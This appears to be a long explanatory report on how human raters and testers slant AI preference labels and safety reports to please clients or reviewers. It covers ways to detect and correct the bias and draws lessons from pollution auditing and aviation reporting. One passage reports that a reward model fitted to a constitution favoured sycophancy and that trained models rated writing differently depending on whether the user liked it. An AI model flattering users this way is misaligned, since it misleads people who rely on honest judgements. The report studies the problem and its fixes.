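A vendor could detect shading by telling two groups of raters opposite things about the client's taste, then having both groups label the same pairs of replies. Nobody seems to have published this experiment yet. To correct the data, the developer also needs to know how large a bias the shading causes.

### Varying what raters hear about the client

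The vendor has to assign raters to the two groups at random. Their sincere preferences will then differ only by chance, so a reliable gap between the groups' labels must come from what they heard. Suppose the warm reply wins 50% of the time in one group and 55% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor needs this many labels from each group:

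n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 0.25 is the variance of a label when choices are evenly split, and 0.05 is the gap. The other two numbers come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The demand experiments suggest that opposite hints would produce a gap of about 0.05. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many labels.

The formula assumes independent labels, but labels from the same rater tend to be correlated. If each rater labels 20 pairs and the correlation between her labels is 0.1, the vendor must multiply the total by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. It then needs about 4,550 labels from about 230 raters in each group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same adjustment for raters who share working conditions.

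The hint shouldn't be worded as an instruction, because a rater who is told "prefer warm replies" and does so is following the instruction rather than shading. The vendor should therefore give both groups the same written guidelines and mention the client's taste only in passing. A vendor with two clients whose tastes differ can do this without lying to anyone.

This experiment measures how raters respond to a new hint, which may differ from how much they already shade. After months of corrections, every rater may be convinced that the client likes warmth. One sentence to the contrary might not change their minds, and the two groups would then shade equally and show no gap. Asking raters afterwards what they thought the client wanted would help reveal this.

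### Comparing signed and anonymous reports

For testers and report writers, a company can randomly ask some people to sign their reports and others to submit them anonymously. Suppose 300 testers in each group say whether a model needs another safety fix before release. If 12% of the signed reports and 20% of the anonymous ones say yes, the gap is eight points, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88/300 + 0.20 × 0.80/300) = 0.030

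The true gap is then probably between 2 and 14 points. Few companies have 600 testers, so most would have to pool the results of several releases. They also can't let testers choose whether to sign, because the most worried testers might choose anonymity.

Anonymity also removes a reason to be careful. If a tenth of the anonymous testers answered at random, the share saying yes would rise from 12% to about 16% without anyone becoming more candid, which would account for half of the apparent gap. The company can check for this by adding factual questions. If the anonymous group answers them as well as the signed group does, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A grudge against the development team is harder to rule out.

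In a small team, a manager may recognise the author of an anonymous report from its contents. Testers who expect this will answer as cautiously as if they had signed, so comparing anonymous reports with signed ones will understate the problem. The comparison will also miss anyone who has sincerely adopted the superior's view, as some of the expert witnesses may have done.

### Randomised response

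Survey researchers have a method that protects people even when somebody can see who gave which answer. Each tester privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. On a one she says yes, on a six she says no, and on any other number she tells the truth. A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether it came from the tester or the die, but the company can still work out how common a sincere yes is:

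observed share = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 30% of the answers are yes, the true share is (0.30 − 0.167)/0.667, or 20%. If only 12% say yes when they answer the same question under their own names, the difference suggests that about eight testers in a hundred are concealing a yes.

Protecting testers with the die makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 testers, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 points if everyone told the truth without the die. The company would need about three times as many testers to get the same precision. The die also protects testers only partly, because yes is the true answer for 56% of those who say it, compared with 20% of all testers.

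Raters could use the die too, marking the warm reply on a one, the blunt reply on a six, and the reply they prefer on any other roll. This has the same effect as reversing one label in six at random. The correction for randomly reversed labels, which increases the error when raters shade, works properly here because the developer knows exactly how often the die reverses a label. But the die hides a single label better than it hides a long record. A rater who would sincerely agree with her reviewer 75% of the time would now agree 67% of the time, while one who would sincerely agree 95% of the time would now agree 80% of the time. After a few hundred labels, the reviewer could tell the two raters apart.

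The method fails if testers don't trust it. If one in ten answers no regardless of the die roll, the observed share falls from 30% to 27% and the estimate from 20% to 15.5%. The method would also miss raters who shade their labels without knowing it, the "blind spot" that Murrie and Boccaccini found among expert witnesses.

### Comparing reports with an independent measure

None of these tests shows what the correct report would have been. To find that out, the developer needs a measurement that the reporter can't influence. The best examples come from economic and environmental statistics, where officials report on results they are responsible for.

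Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. Light is a crude guide to the size of an economy. But the method requires only that, without manipulation, the relationship between light and reported GDP should be the same in autocracies as in democracies. In simplified form, it estimates

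growth in reported GDP = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in light

If b is positive, the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than elsewhere. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

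An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tested whether autocracies differ in some other way that affects how light relates to GDP, such as connecting villages to the grid at a different rate or having less competent statisticians. It tested several other explanations too, and none accounted for the result. It also found that the discrepancy was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. The discrepancy appeared in investment and government spending, where the figures come from the government itself, but not in private consumption or trade, which can be checked against household surveys and trading partners' figures. Differences in village electrification seem unlikely to produce this pattern.

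Chinese cities replaced human reporting of air pollution with automated monitoring on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared readings just before and just after each switch. Across 654 such comparisons, they found that reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of dust and soot in the air, rose at once by 35% and stayed higher, which means the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. They also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

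Real pollution could have risen on the same days. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis, confirmed the main result and checked it against satellite measurements, which showed no jump in the full sample and one too small to matter in part of it. They also note that online searches for face masks rose by 200% after automation and searches for air filters by 28%, which suggests that many residents had believed the earlier reports.

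An independent measure can also have faults. Fisman, Wang and Ye used satellite data to look for tampering after 2016, when private firms took over China's monitoring stations. In some cities, the readings on the ground fell while the satellite readings didn't. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, points out that the satellite data average pollution over areas 10 kilometres across. If a city moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the air there would really improve while the satellite average stayed the same, which would look just like tampering. People can tamper with automatic instruments too. Yang reports that people in Linfen blocked air inlets and sprayed water on sensors, lowering the readings by 30–50%.

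A developer could apply Martinez's method to replies that contain computer code. It would need hidden tests of whether the code works and two groups of raters, only one of which the client reviews. If the reviewed group scores warm replies higher than the other group does, even when the code works equally well, the review probably explains the difference. Users' thumbs-up ratings would be a poor substitute for the hidden tests, because users can like flattery for their own reasons.

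This test's main weakness is that most questions of taste have no hidden answer. In a Harris School of Public Policy *Q&A*, Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that third parties can check. Raters may likewise shade their reports least on questions with checkable answers. If so, a developer who finds no shading on code would learn little about how raters judge comforting words.

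### Why consistency tests miss the problem

A much cheaper test is to show raters the same item twice and see whether they contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored out of 100. In PRISM, which contains chatbot ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave a score of 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

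In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so these contradictions weren't random noise around a common average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Background and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't screen for it by selecting annotators on those traits.

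The new verdicts were not necessarily better. An annotator who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, which may be partly why the consistent annotators saw more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

If some raters shade their reports, filtering out raters who contradict themselves can make the bias worse, because a rater who always marks the warm reply to please the client never contradicts herself. Suppose 25 of 100 raters do this, and the other 75 are sincere but find the choice close, picking the blunt reply 60% of the time. The blunt reply gets 45% of the labels. If the vendor drops the 33 raters who contradict themselves most, it drops only sincere raters. The shading raters' share of the panel rises from 25% to 37%, and the blunt reply's share of the labels falls to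 38%.

A consistency test can detect shading only if the vendor changes something that matters to a rater who wants to please. For example, the vendor could show her the same pair of responses twice, under different clients' names. A sincere rater would mostly repeat her choice, while one who shades would switch if she thought the clients' tastes differed. Because raters sometimes switch even when the client stays the same, the vendor can measure that rate over many pairs and subtract it from the rate when the client changes.

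### Looking for drift in the records

Vendors could also look for shading in their existing records. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes such an audit for a different problem, the strain of working with distressing material. It hypothesizes, but doesn't test, that strained raters come to prefer replies that immediately validate the user's feelings and are slow to offer advice.

Anyone could carry out part of the proposed audit on a public model. An auditor writes 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each. The auditor then measures features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings and how many sentences of validation come before the advice. If strain caused the pattern, it should be strongest on the distressing prompts, whereas a general taste for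 warmth should affect all the prompts about equally. But differences between models could also come from their training data or design, so according to the paper, only data about raters or a controlled experiment could show that strain was the cause.

The rest of the audit needs a vendor's private records, including timestamps, rater identities and the dates when instructions changed. An investigator would look for raters whose preferences shift over time, especially on certain topics, and for groups whose preferences shift together. To study the wish to please, the investigator could count the corrections a rater has received instead of measuring how much distressing material she has read. Corrections should affect her answers to questions of taste more than her answers to questions of fact, and the preferences of raters under the same reviewer should shift in the same direction.

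Suppose that raters under a reviewer who likes warmth choose the warm reply 50% of the time in their first week and 58% in their eighth, while raters under other reviewers go from 50% to 52%. The first group's increase is six percentage points larger, and the reviewer probably caused that difference. Having everyone relabel a fixed set of pairs would rule out changes in the replies as the cause. We still couldn't tell from the records whether the reviewer was teaching the client's written rules or her own taste, and raters who started shading on their first day would show no change.

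### Correcting many labels with a few protected ones

A developer who suspects shading can still use the data. It can collect a small number of protected labels, meaning labels given when the rater has nothing to gain by pleasing anyone, and use them to measure the bias in the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many machine predictions. The ordinary labels can take the place of the predictions here, because the method works even when the predictions are biased.

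Suppose a developer has ordinary labels for 10,000 pairs, and the blunt reply wins 45% of them. It picks another 400 pairs at random from the same source, and gets both an ordinary and a protected label from the same rater for each. On these pairs, the blunt reply wins 45% of the ordinary labels and 60% of the protected ones. The bias is therefore −15 points, and the corrected share is

45% − (45% − 60%) = 60%

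The standard error has two parts. In the small set, the two labels differ on 15% of pairs, always in the same direction, so the difference has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. The ordinary labels in the large set have a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. Together they give

√(0.1275/400 + 0.2475/10,000) = 0.019

The corrected estimate is 60%, give or take about four points. The 400 protected labels alone would have given the same estimate with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the ordinary labels add as much precision as about 300 more protected labels would.

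*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more flexible version of the formula:

corrected share = λ × (ordinary share in the large set) + average of (protected − λ × ordinary) in the small set

In the averages, a label counts as 1 if the blunt reply wins and 0 if it loses. The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the ordinary labels. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the ordinary labels. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a good choice makes it more precise. The best weight in this example is about 0.7.

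| Labels used | Estimated share for the blunt reply | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary labels, uncorrected | 45% | 0.5 points |
| 400 protected labels alone | 60% | 2.4 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 60% | 1.9 points |
| Both, λ = 0.7 | 60% | 1.7 points |
| Both, λ = 1, protected labels from different raters | 60% | 3.5 points |

The estimate in the first row has by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only wrong one. The last row assumes that one rater's label doesn't help predict another's, as could happen if every pair were equally close. Subtracting the ordinary labels then only adds noise, so the developer would do better to ignore them.

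Estimating the best weight from the data avoids most, but not all, of this loss. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that this adaptive method can do worse than using the protected labels alone when the protected and ordinary labels are only weakly related. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between the two is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of protected labels. This minimum is 0.05 for 400 protected labels and 0.14 for 50. In the example the correlation is 0.74, so the ordinary labels are well worth using.

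A developer can also work out in advance how many protected labels to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for this and warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels will collect too few labels. To reduce the standard error to one point, the developer in the example needs about 1,700 protected labels with λ = 1, compared with 2,400 if it doesn't use the ordinary labels.

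To use the result in training, the developer must convert it into a change in reward. A corrected share of 60% again gives a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the blunt reply, now with a standard error of about 0.08. Shading had added 0.61 to the reward of warm replies, so the developer could subtract that amount. Unlike the agreement penalty, this restores the raters' sincere ranking.

### When the correction does not carry over

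Correcting for the average bias can give the wrong figure for every kind of message. In the earlier case, raters shade only on messages from distressed users, which make up a tenth of the data. The blunt reply wins 30% of the time on those messages and 60% on the rest, so its overall share is 57%. Adding the average bias of three points to every message gives 33% for distressed users and 63% for everyone else. The true figure is 60% for both groups, so the first is still 27 points too low and the second is now three points too high.

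The developer can avoid this by estimating the bias separately for each kind of message, if it knows which kinds matter. But a random sample of 400 pairs would include only about 40 from distressed users, so the estimated bias of 30 points for those pairs would have a standard error of about seven points. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but a bias of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Collecting extra protected labels for pairs from distressed users would help.

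The correction can also go out of date. After training, the policy writes different replies from those in the original sample. Its warm replies, for example, may have grown from one kind sentence to three paragraphs, and raters may shade their judgments of these more or less than before. A new reviewer may also have different preferences. The developer therefore needs some new protected labels with each batch.

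The method depends on the protected labels being sincere. If raters distrusted the promise of protection and still shaded half as often as before, the blunt reply would win 52.5% of the protected labels, and the corrected estimate would also be 52.5%. Its standard error would not reflect this bias. Careless raters cause a similar problem, because random answers move the protected share towards 50%.

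### Limiting what the reward model can learn

The correction requires the developer to know which trait the raters are favouring. Another approach restricts what the reward model can learn from any label. The model receives a reply's scores on a fixed list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of the reply itself, and learns only how much weight to give each criterion. It therefore can't learn a bias towards anything that the scores don't reveal.

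*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Admissions staff had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then created biased versions by adding up to 2.5 points on average to men's scores and subtracting the same amount from women's. They trained one model on the applications' text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) and another on 396 criteria that matter to admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations.

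The first model learned the bias, although the researchers had not given it gender as a separate input. Given one man's application and one woman's, the embeddings could be used to identify which was the woman's 99.6% of the time. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues lowered this only to 81.2%. With the largest bias, almost no women were among the first model's top fifth of applicants. The rubric model showed virtually no bias, and the share of women in its top fifth stayed stable.

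Here too, an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the wrong model. The models that used text embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric model did, but the rubric model predicted the original scores better.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots. They turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three smaller AI models scored replies on these criteria and ranked the replies according to the constitution. The researchers fitted the weights to the rankings, used the resulting reward to choose the best reply to each prompt, and trained the models on those replies.

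For one of the three, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted reward favoured sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could replace this preference with a penalty because it was a single positive weight, rather than being spread across millions of parameters as in an ordinary reward model. They then asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on a type of writing they hadn't seen in training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

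In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues put gender stereotypes into the preference labels for job recommendations by reversing a growing share of the labels that went against the stereotype, until every label agreed with it. Models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as this share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. With rubric-based rewards, the recommendations changed little. The rubric had a criterion for whether a response treated people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

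A client's taste for warmth would be harder to keep out. One criterion in this rubric is care grounded in the user's situation, and warm replies would probably score well on it. If raters shaded their labels towards warmth, the reward model could put too much weight on that criterion. Isley and colleagues describe a similar risk in admissions. If women are more likely to have done public service, labels biased against women may teach the model to undervalue public service.

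These experiments also leave practical questions open. Gaebler and colleagues used rankings by AI models, not people, and chose among replies they had already collected. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test of the reward, because the policy could find new replies that score well on the rubric without being good. Leaving warmth off the list wouldn't solve the problem either, since the reward model could use related criteria instead.

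The rubric makes the weight on warmth visible, but the developer still needs protected labels to tell whether that weight is too high. The developer could fit most of the weights to its large set of ordinary labels, then use the protected labels to set the few weights it suspects raters have shaded.

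## Changing who pays, assigns and checks the reporter

Correcting labels that raters slanted to please their superiors leaves the raters with the same reasons to slant the next batch. A developer or regulator could instead change who chooses reporters, who pays them and who checks their work. The best evidence that this can help comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

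Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. An auditor who reported high readings could expect the plant to hire someone else next time. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

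Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
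- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated some readings at these plants, without warning the auditors beforehand.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in chimney gases, and that 73% were just under it, at 75–100% of the legal maximum. When the colleges measured the dust, 59% of their readings were over the limit and only 19% were just under it. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'.

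The reform cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, auditors still put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, while the colleges put 14% there. The reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms, since several audit firms worked under both systems at once and were 18 points less likely to report a legal reading at a reformed plant than at an unreformed one.

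The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of legal readings hardly changed, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on an honest report when it showed extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

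Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. With checks but no random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract more clients. With random assignment at the old fee, auditors couldn't afford to do the work.

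The evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate effect is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The other plants showed no such jump, but something else could have changed at the reformed plants at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

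### From chimneys to chatbots

Each part of the reform has a rough equivalent in AI work.

| Gujarat | Outside evaluator of an AI model | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | An independent body draws the evaluator from a list of qualified ones | The vendor assigns reviewers at random and changes them often |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the same fee whatever the report says | The rater earns a fixed rate, and the client can't choose which raters stay |
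| Unannounced repeat readings | A second laboratory reruns a fifth of the tests | Independent experts recheck a sample of factual answers |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for results that match the reruns | A bonus for right answers to factual questions |

The reform suits outside evaluators best. A developer, like a polluting plant, can often choose who examines it, and it would usually prefer a favorable report. If evaluators were chosen at random and paid a fixed fee, a blunt evaluator would be as likely to be assigned again as a lenient one, so she would have less reason to soften her findings. A second laboratory could also repeat many of her tests. Suppose she reports that a model gives dangerous advice to 6% of insistent users. The laboratory reruns 100 of these conversations and finds 12 dangerous answers. If the true rate were 6%, 12 or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the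 time.

But few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, whereas 34 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the second year. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's accounts. The researchers raised the money for the central pool in their study, but a permanent fund would need a levy or public money, and evaluators might then try to please whoever ran it.

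The comparison fits raters less well. The plants wanted false readings, but a developer collecting labels usually wants to know which reply is better, so its interests are closer to the regulator's. It also pays the raters itself. Paying them from a central pool instead would do little if a reviewer still marked them down for disagreeing with her.

Preferences are also harder to check than pollution. If the college and the auditor measure the same chimney on the same day and get very different results, at least one reading is wrong. If one rater prefers the warm reply to the panicking presenter and another prefers the blunt one, both may be sincere. In its second year, the Gujarat reform paid auditors for matching the college's readings, just as the boss in Prendergast's model pays for agreement. An auditor had to measure the pollution to predict the college's reading, but a rater may be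 able to predict her reviewer's choice without reading the replies closely.

### When gold questions reward honest work

A gold question gives the vendor something like a repeat reading, because the vendor already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models how raters respond to such tests. In one version of the model, a rater reads some items carefully and guesses on the rest. The company can't see how many she reads, so it pays a basic wage plus a bonus if she does well enough on the gold questions.

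If her effort were fixed, a longer test would very quickly become reliable. But as the test gets longer, luck matters less, and she can ease off until she is only just safe. Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of a rater who works as hard as the company wants missing the bonus therefore falls only in proportion to

1/√(n log n)

where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces this chance by a factor of about 2.4. If the company instead pays for each right answer, its loss from not seeing her effort falls faster, in proportion to 1/n, but it has less precise control over how hard she works.

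The model implies that gold questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the other items. A related paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains why checking raters against experts works poorly when people legitimately disagree. Suppose 60% of careful people, including experts, prefer the blunt reply. A careful rater will agree with an expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a rater who clicks at random will agree 50% of the time. The vendor would need about 4,900 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two raters. If 90% of careful people prefer the blunt reply, it would need about 17.

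*How Humans Help LLMs* instead proposes checking whether raters give the same answer when shown the same item again. Like other consistency tests, this catches careless raters but not those who consistently slant their labels, and its underlying model treats bad labels as random.

Liu, Cai and their co-authors also tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two replies in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. One ordinary pair offered a bullied pupil either advice to talk to an adult or tips for bullying the other child anonymously. Half the participants saw gold pairs that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same pairs with an instruction to pick a particular reply. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic pay by getting both gold questions right.

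| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, both gold answers right | Accuracy on other pairs, at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions seem to have separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, but the four-point advantage could easily be chance with 45 people in each group and seven ordinary pairs per person. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying for gold answers makes people work harder.

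It also doesn't test for shading, because the pairs had fairly obvious answers and nobody hinted at what a client wanted. An invented example shows how much the type of question matters. Raters earn a $10 bonus for getting at least eight of ten gold questions right. In one version, they pick the reply that gives the correct dose of a medicine, and a careful rater is right 95% of the time. In the other, they choose between a warm reply and a blunt one, and the gold answer is the one the client prefers, which is the warm reply nine times in ten. A sincere rater agrees with the client 60% of the time.

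| Rater | Chance of the bonus, questions about doses | Chance of the bonus, questions about taste |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 5% | 5% |
| Reads carefully and answers sincerely | 99% | 17% |
| Marks the warmer reply without checking anything else | 5% | 93% |

The third row assumes that the warmer reply gives the right dose half the time. Raters earn the bonus on dose questions by reading the replies, but on questions of taste a sincere rater can expect $1.70 and one who automatically marks the warm reply can expect $9.30. The test therefore pays people to shade their ratings and to stop reading.

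If raters notice that only certain questions of fact, such as those about doses, count towards the bonus, they can read those carefully and guess on the rest. A vendor could avoid this by asking "which reply is better?" every time and including some pairs in which one reply contains a dangerous mistake. If the dangerous reply is the warmer one in half of these pairs, a rater who always picks the warmer reply will fail.

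Someone independent of the client also needs to choose the gold answers. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select the pairs it ranked with the most confidence, and suggest that experts could then filter the list. If the raters whose judgements trained that model favoured warmth, it might rank the warmer reply higher with great confidence even when that reply was worse. The gold questions would then train new raters to repeat the old raters' bias.

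### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

Some reporters fear the people who read their reports, however they are paid. American aviation dealt with this by changing who received the reports. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

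The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations, opened a reporting scheme in May 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Aviation workers still had misgivings about trusting an enforcement agency with their reports, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish the workers, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976.

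The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current rules. Anyone may send NASA a report about a danger or a mistake. NASA's analysts can contact the reporter with questions. They then delete all names and send back the part of the form that identified her, with a date stamp, as a receipt. The FAA may not try to find out who wrote a report or use it to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

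Reporters also get some protection if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend her licence if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without this waiver, but not without the ban on using the reports themselves.

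People have used the system heavily. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the number of reports as about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Reynard wrote that reporters admitted human errors in more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports. This record is better evidence that people trust the system than of how much good it does, because nobody knows how many of these people would have written to the FAA instead, or how many accidents the reports have prevented.

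The reports are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The FAA warns that NASA doesn't verify most of them, that many incidents go unreported, and that some people write mainly to reduce their own blame. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics only 3%, which doesn't mean that mechanics see few dangers. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, so the reports are selected again after people decide whether to write.

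An AI reporting system would have the same problem. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice 200 times and another 100 times, but testers report 10% of the first model's failures and 30% of the second's. The system would receive 20 reports about the more dangerous model and 30 about the safer one. The reports could still reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, which is what the FAA considers such data useful for.

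Such a system would suit testers who have found a fault and raters who want to report pressure from a reviewer. A vendor could adopt a version of the waiver, so that a rater who promptly admitted changing labels to satisfy her reviewer wouldn't lose her job for it. But ASRS reporters are protected partly because there are so many of them, and a small team of testers wouldn't have that protection. ASRS also can't make anyone fix a problem, so an AI version would need readers who are more willing to act than the OpenAI executives who overruled their testers.

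### Hiding the client and separating review from pay

A vendor could also hide the client's identity from raters, who can't favour a client they know nothing about. No published experiment seems to have tested this with preference labels. Raters also learn a client's taste from corrections, so the vendor would have to hide that too. It could, for instance, mix several clients' work and not tell raters what reviewers thought about close calls.

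Blinding raters is a mistake when the client wants them to apply its taste, because they need to know what that taste is. Blinding also stops raters from refusing work for a company or purpose they object to. A vendor could reduce this harm by describing the purpose and letting raters decline whole categories of work.

Reviewers may need blinding too. If a reviewer labels each pair before she sees the rater's choice, she can't simply approve it or look for reasons to reject it. If she also doesn't know who the rater is, she can't punish someone who has argued with her before.

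Separating review from pay goes further, since the reviewer can then correct a rater without affecting the rater's income. The nearest evidence comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

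Neither study assigned raters to a payment scheme at random, and the agencies' clients had a clearer interest in high ratings than most AI developers have in a particular label. Still, the first study suggests that an organisation can get better judgements from staff who are further removed from its sales. An annotation company could have its reviewers report to someone who isn't responsible for keeping the client.

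### What protection costs

Honest work costs more than invented data. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price of an audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air, though they call these numbers far from definitive. A client that pays too little for labels may likewise get guesses. A rater who needs 90 seconds to read two replies can read at most 40 pairs an hour. If the vendor expects 60 comparisons in that time, she has to guess on the other 20.

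Protecting raters also makes them harder to hold to account. If nobody can connect a label to the person who gave it, the vendor can't retrain a rater who misunderstood the task or remove one who has a chatbot do the work. The aviation system offers a possible compromise, because NASA keeps the reporter's name only until it has asked its questions. An outside body could hold the raters' names and release one only if that rater failed too many factual gold questions.

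Raters may also become careless once nobody pays them to agree, which Prendergast gives as the reason firms can't simply abandon incentive pay. For preference labels, some carelessness may be acceptable. If 60% of sincere choices favour the blunt reply and raters guess on half of the pairs, the blunt reply still wins 55% of the time. The developer needs about four times as many labels to be equally sure of the ranking, but the ranking is still correct. If shading has already reversed the ranking, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

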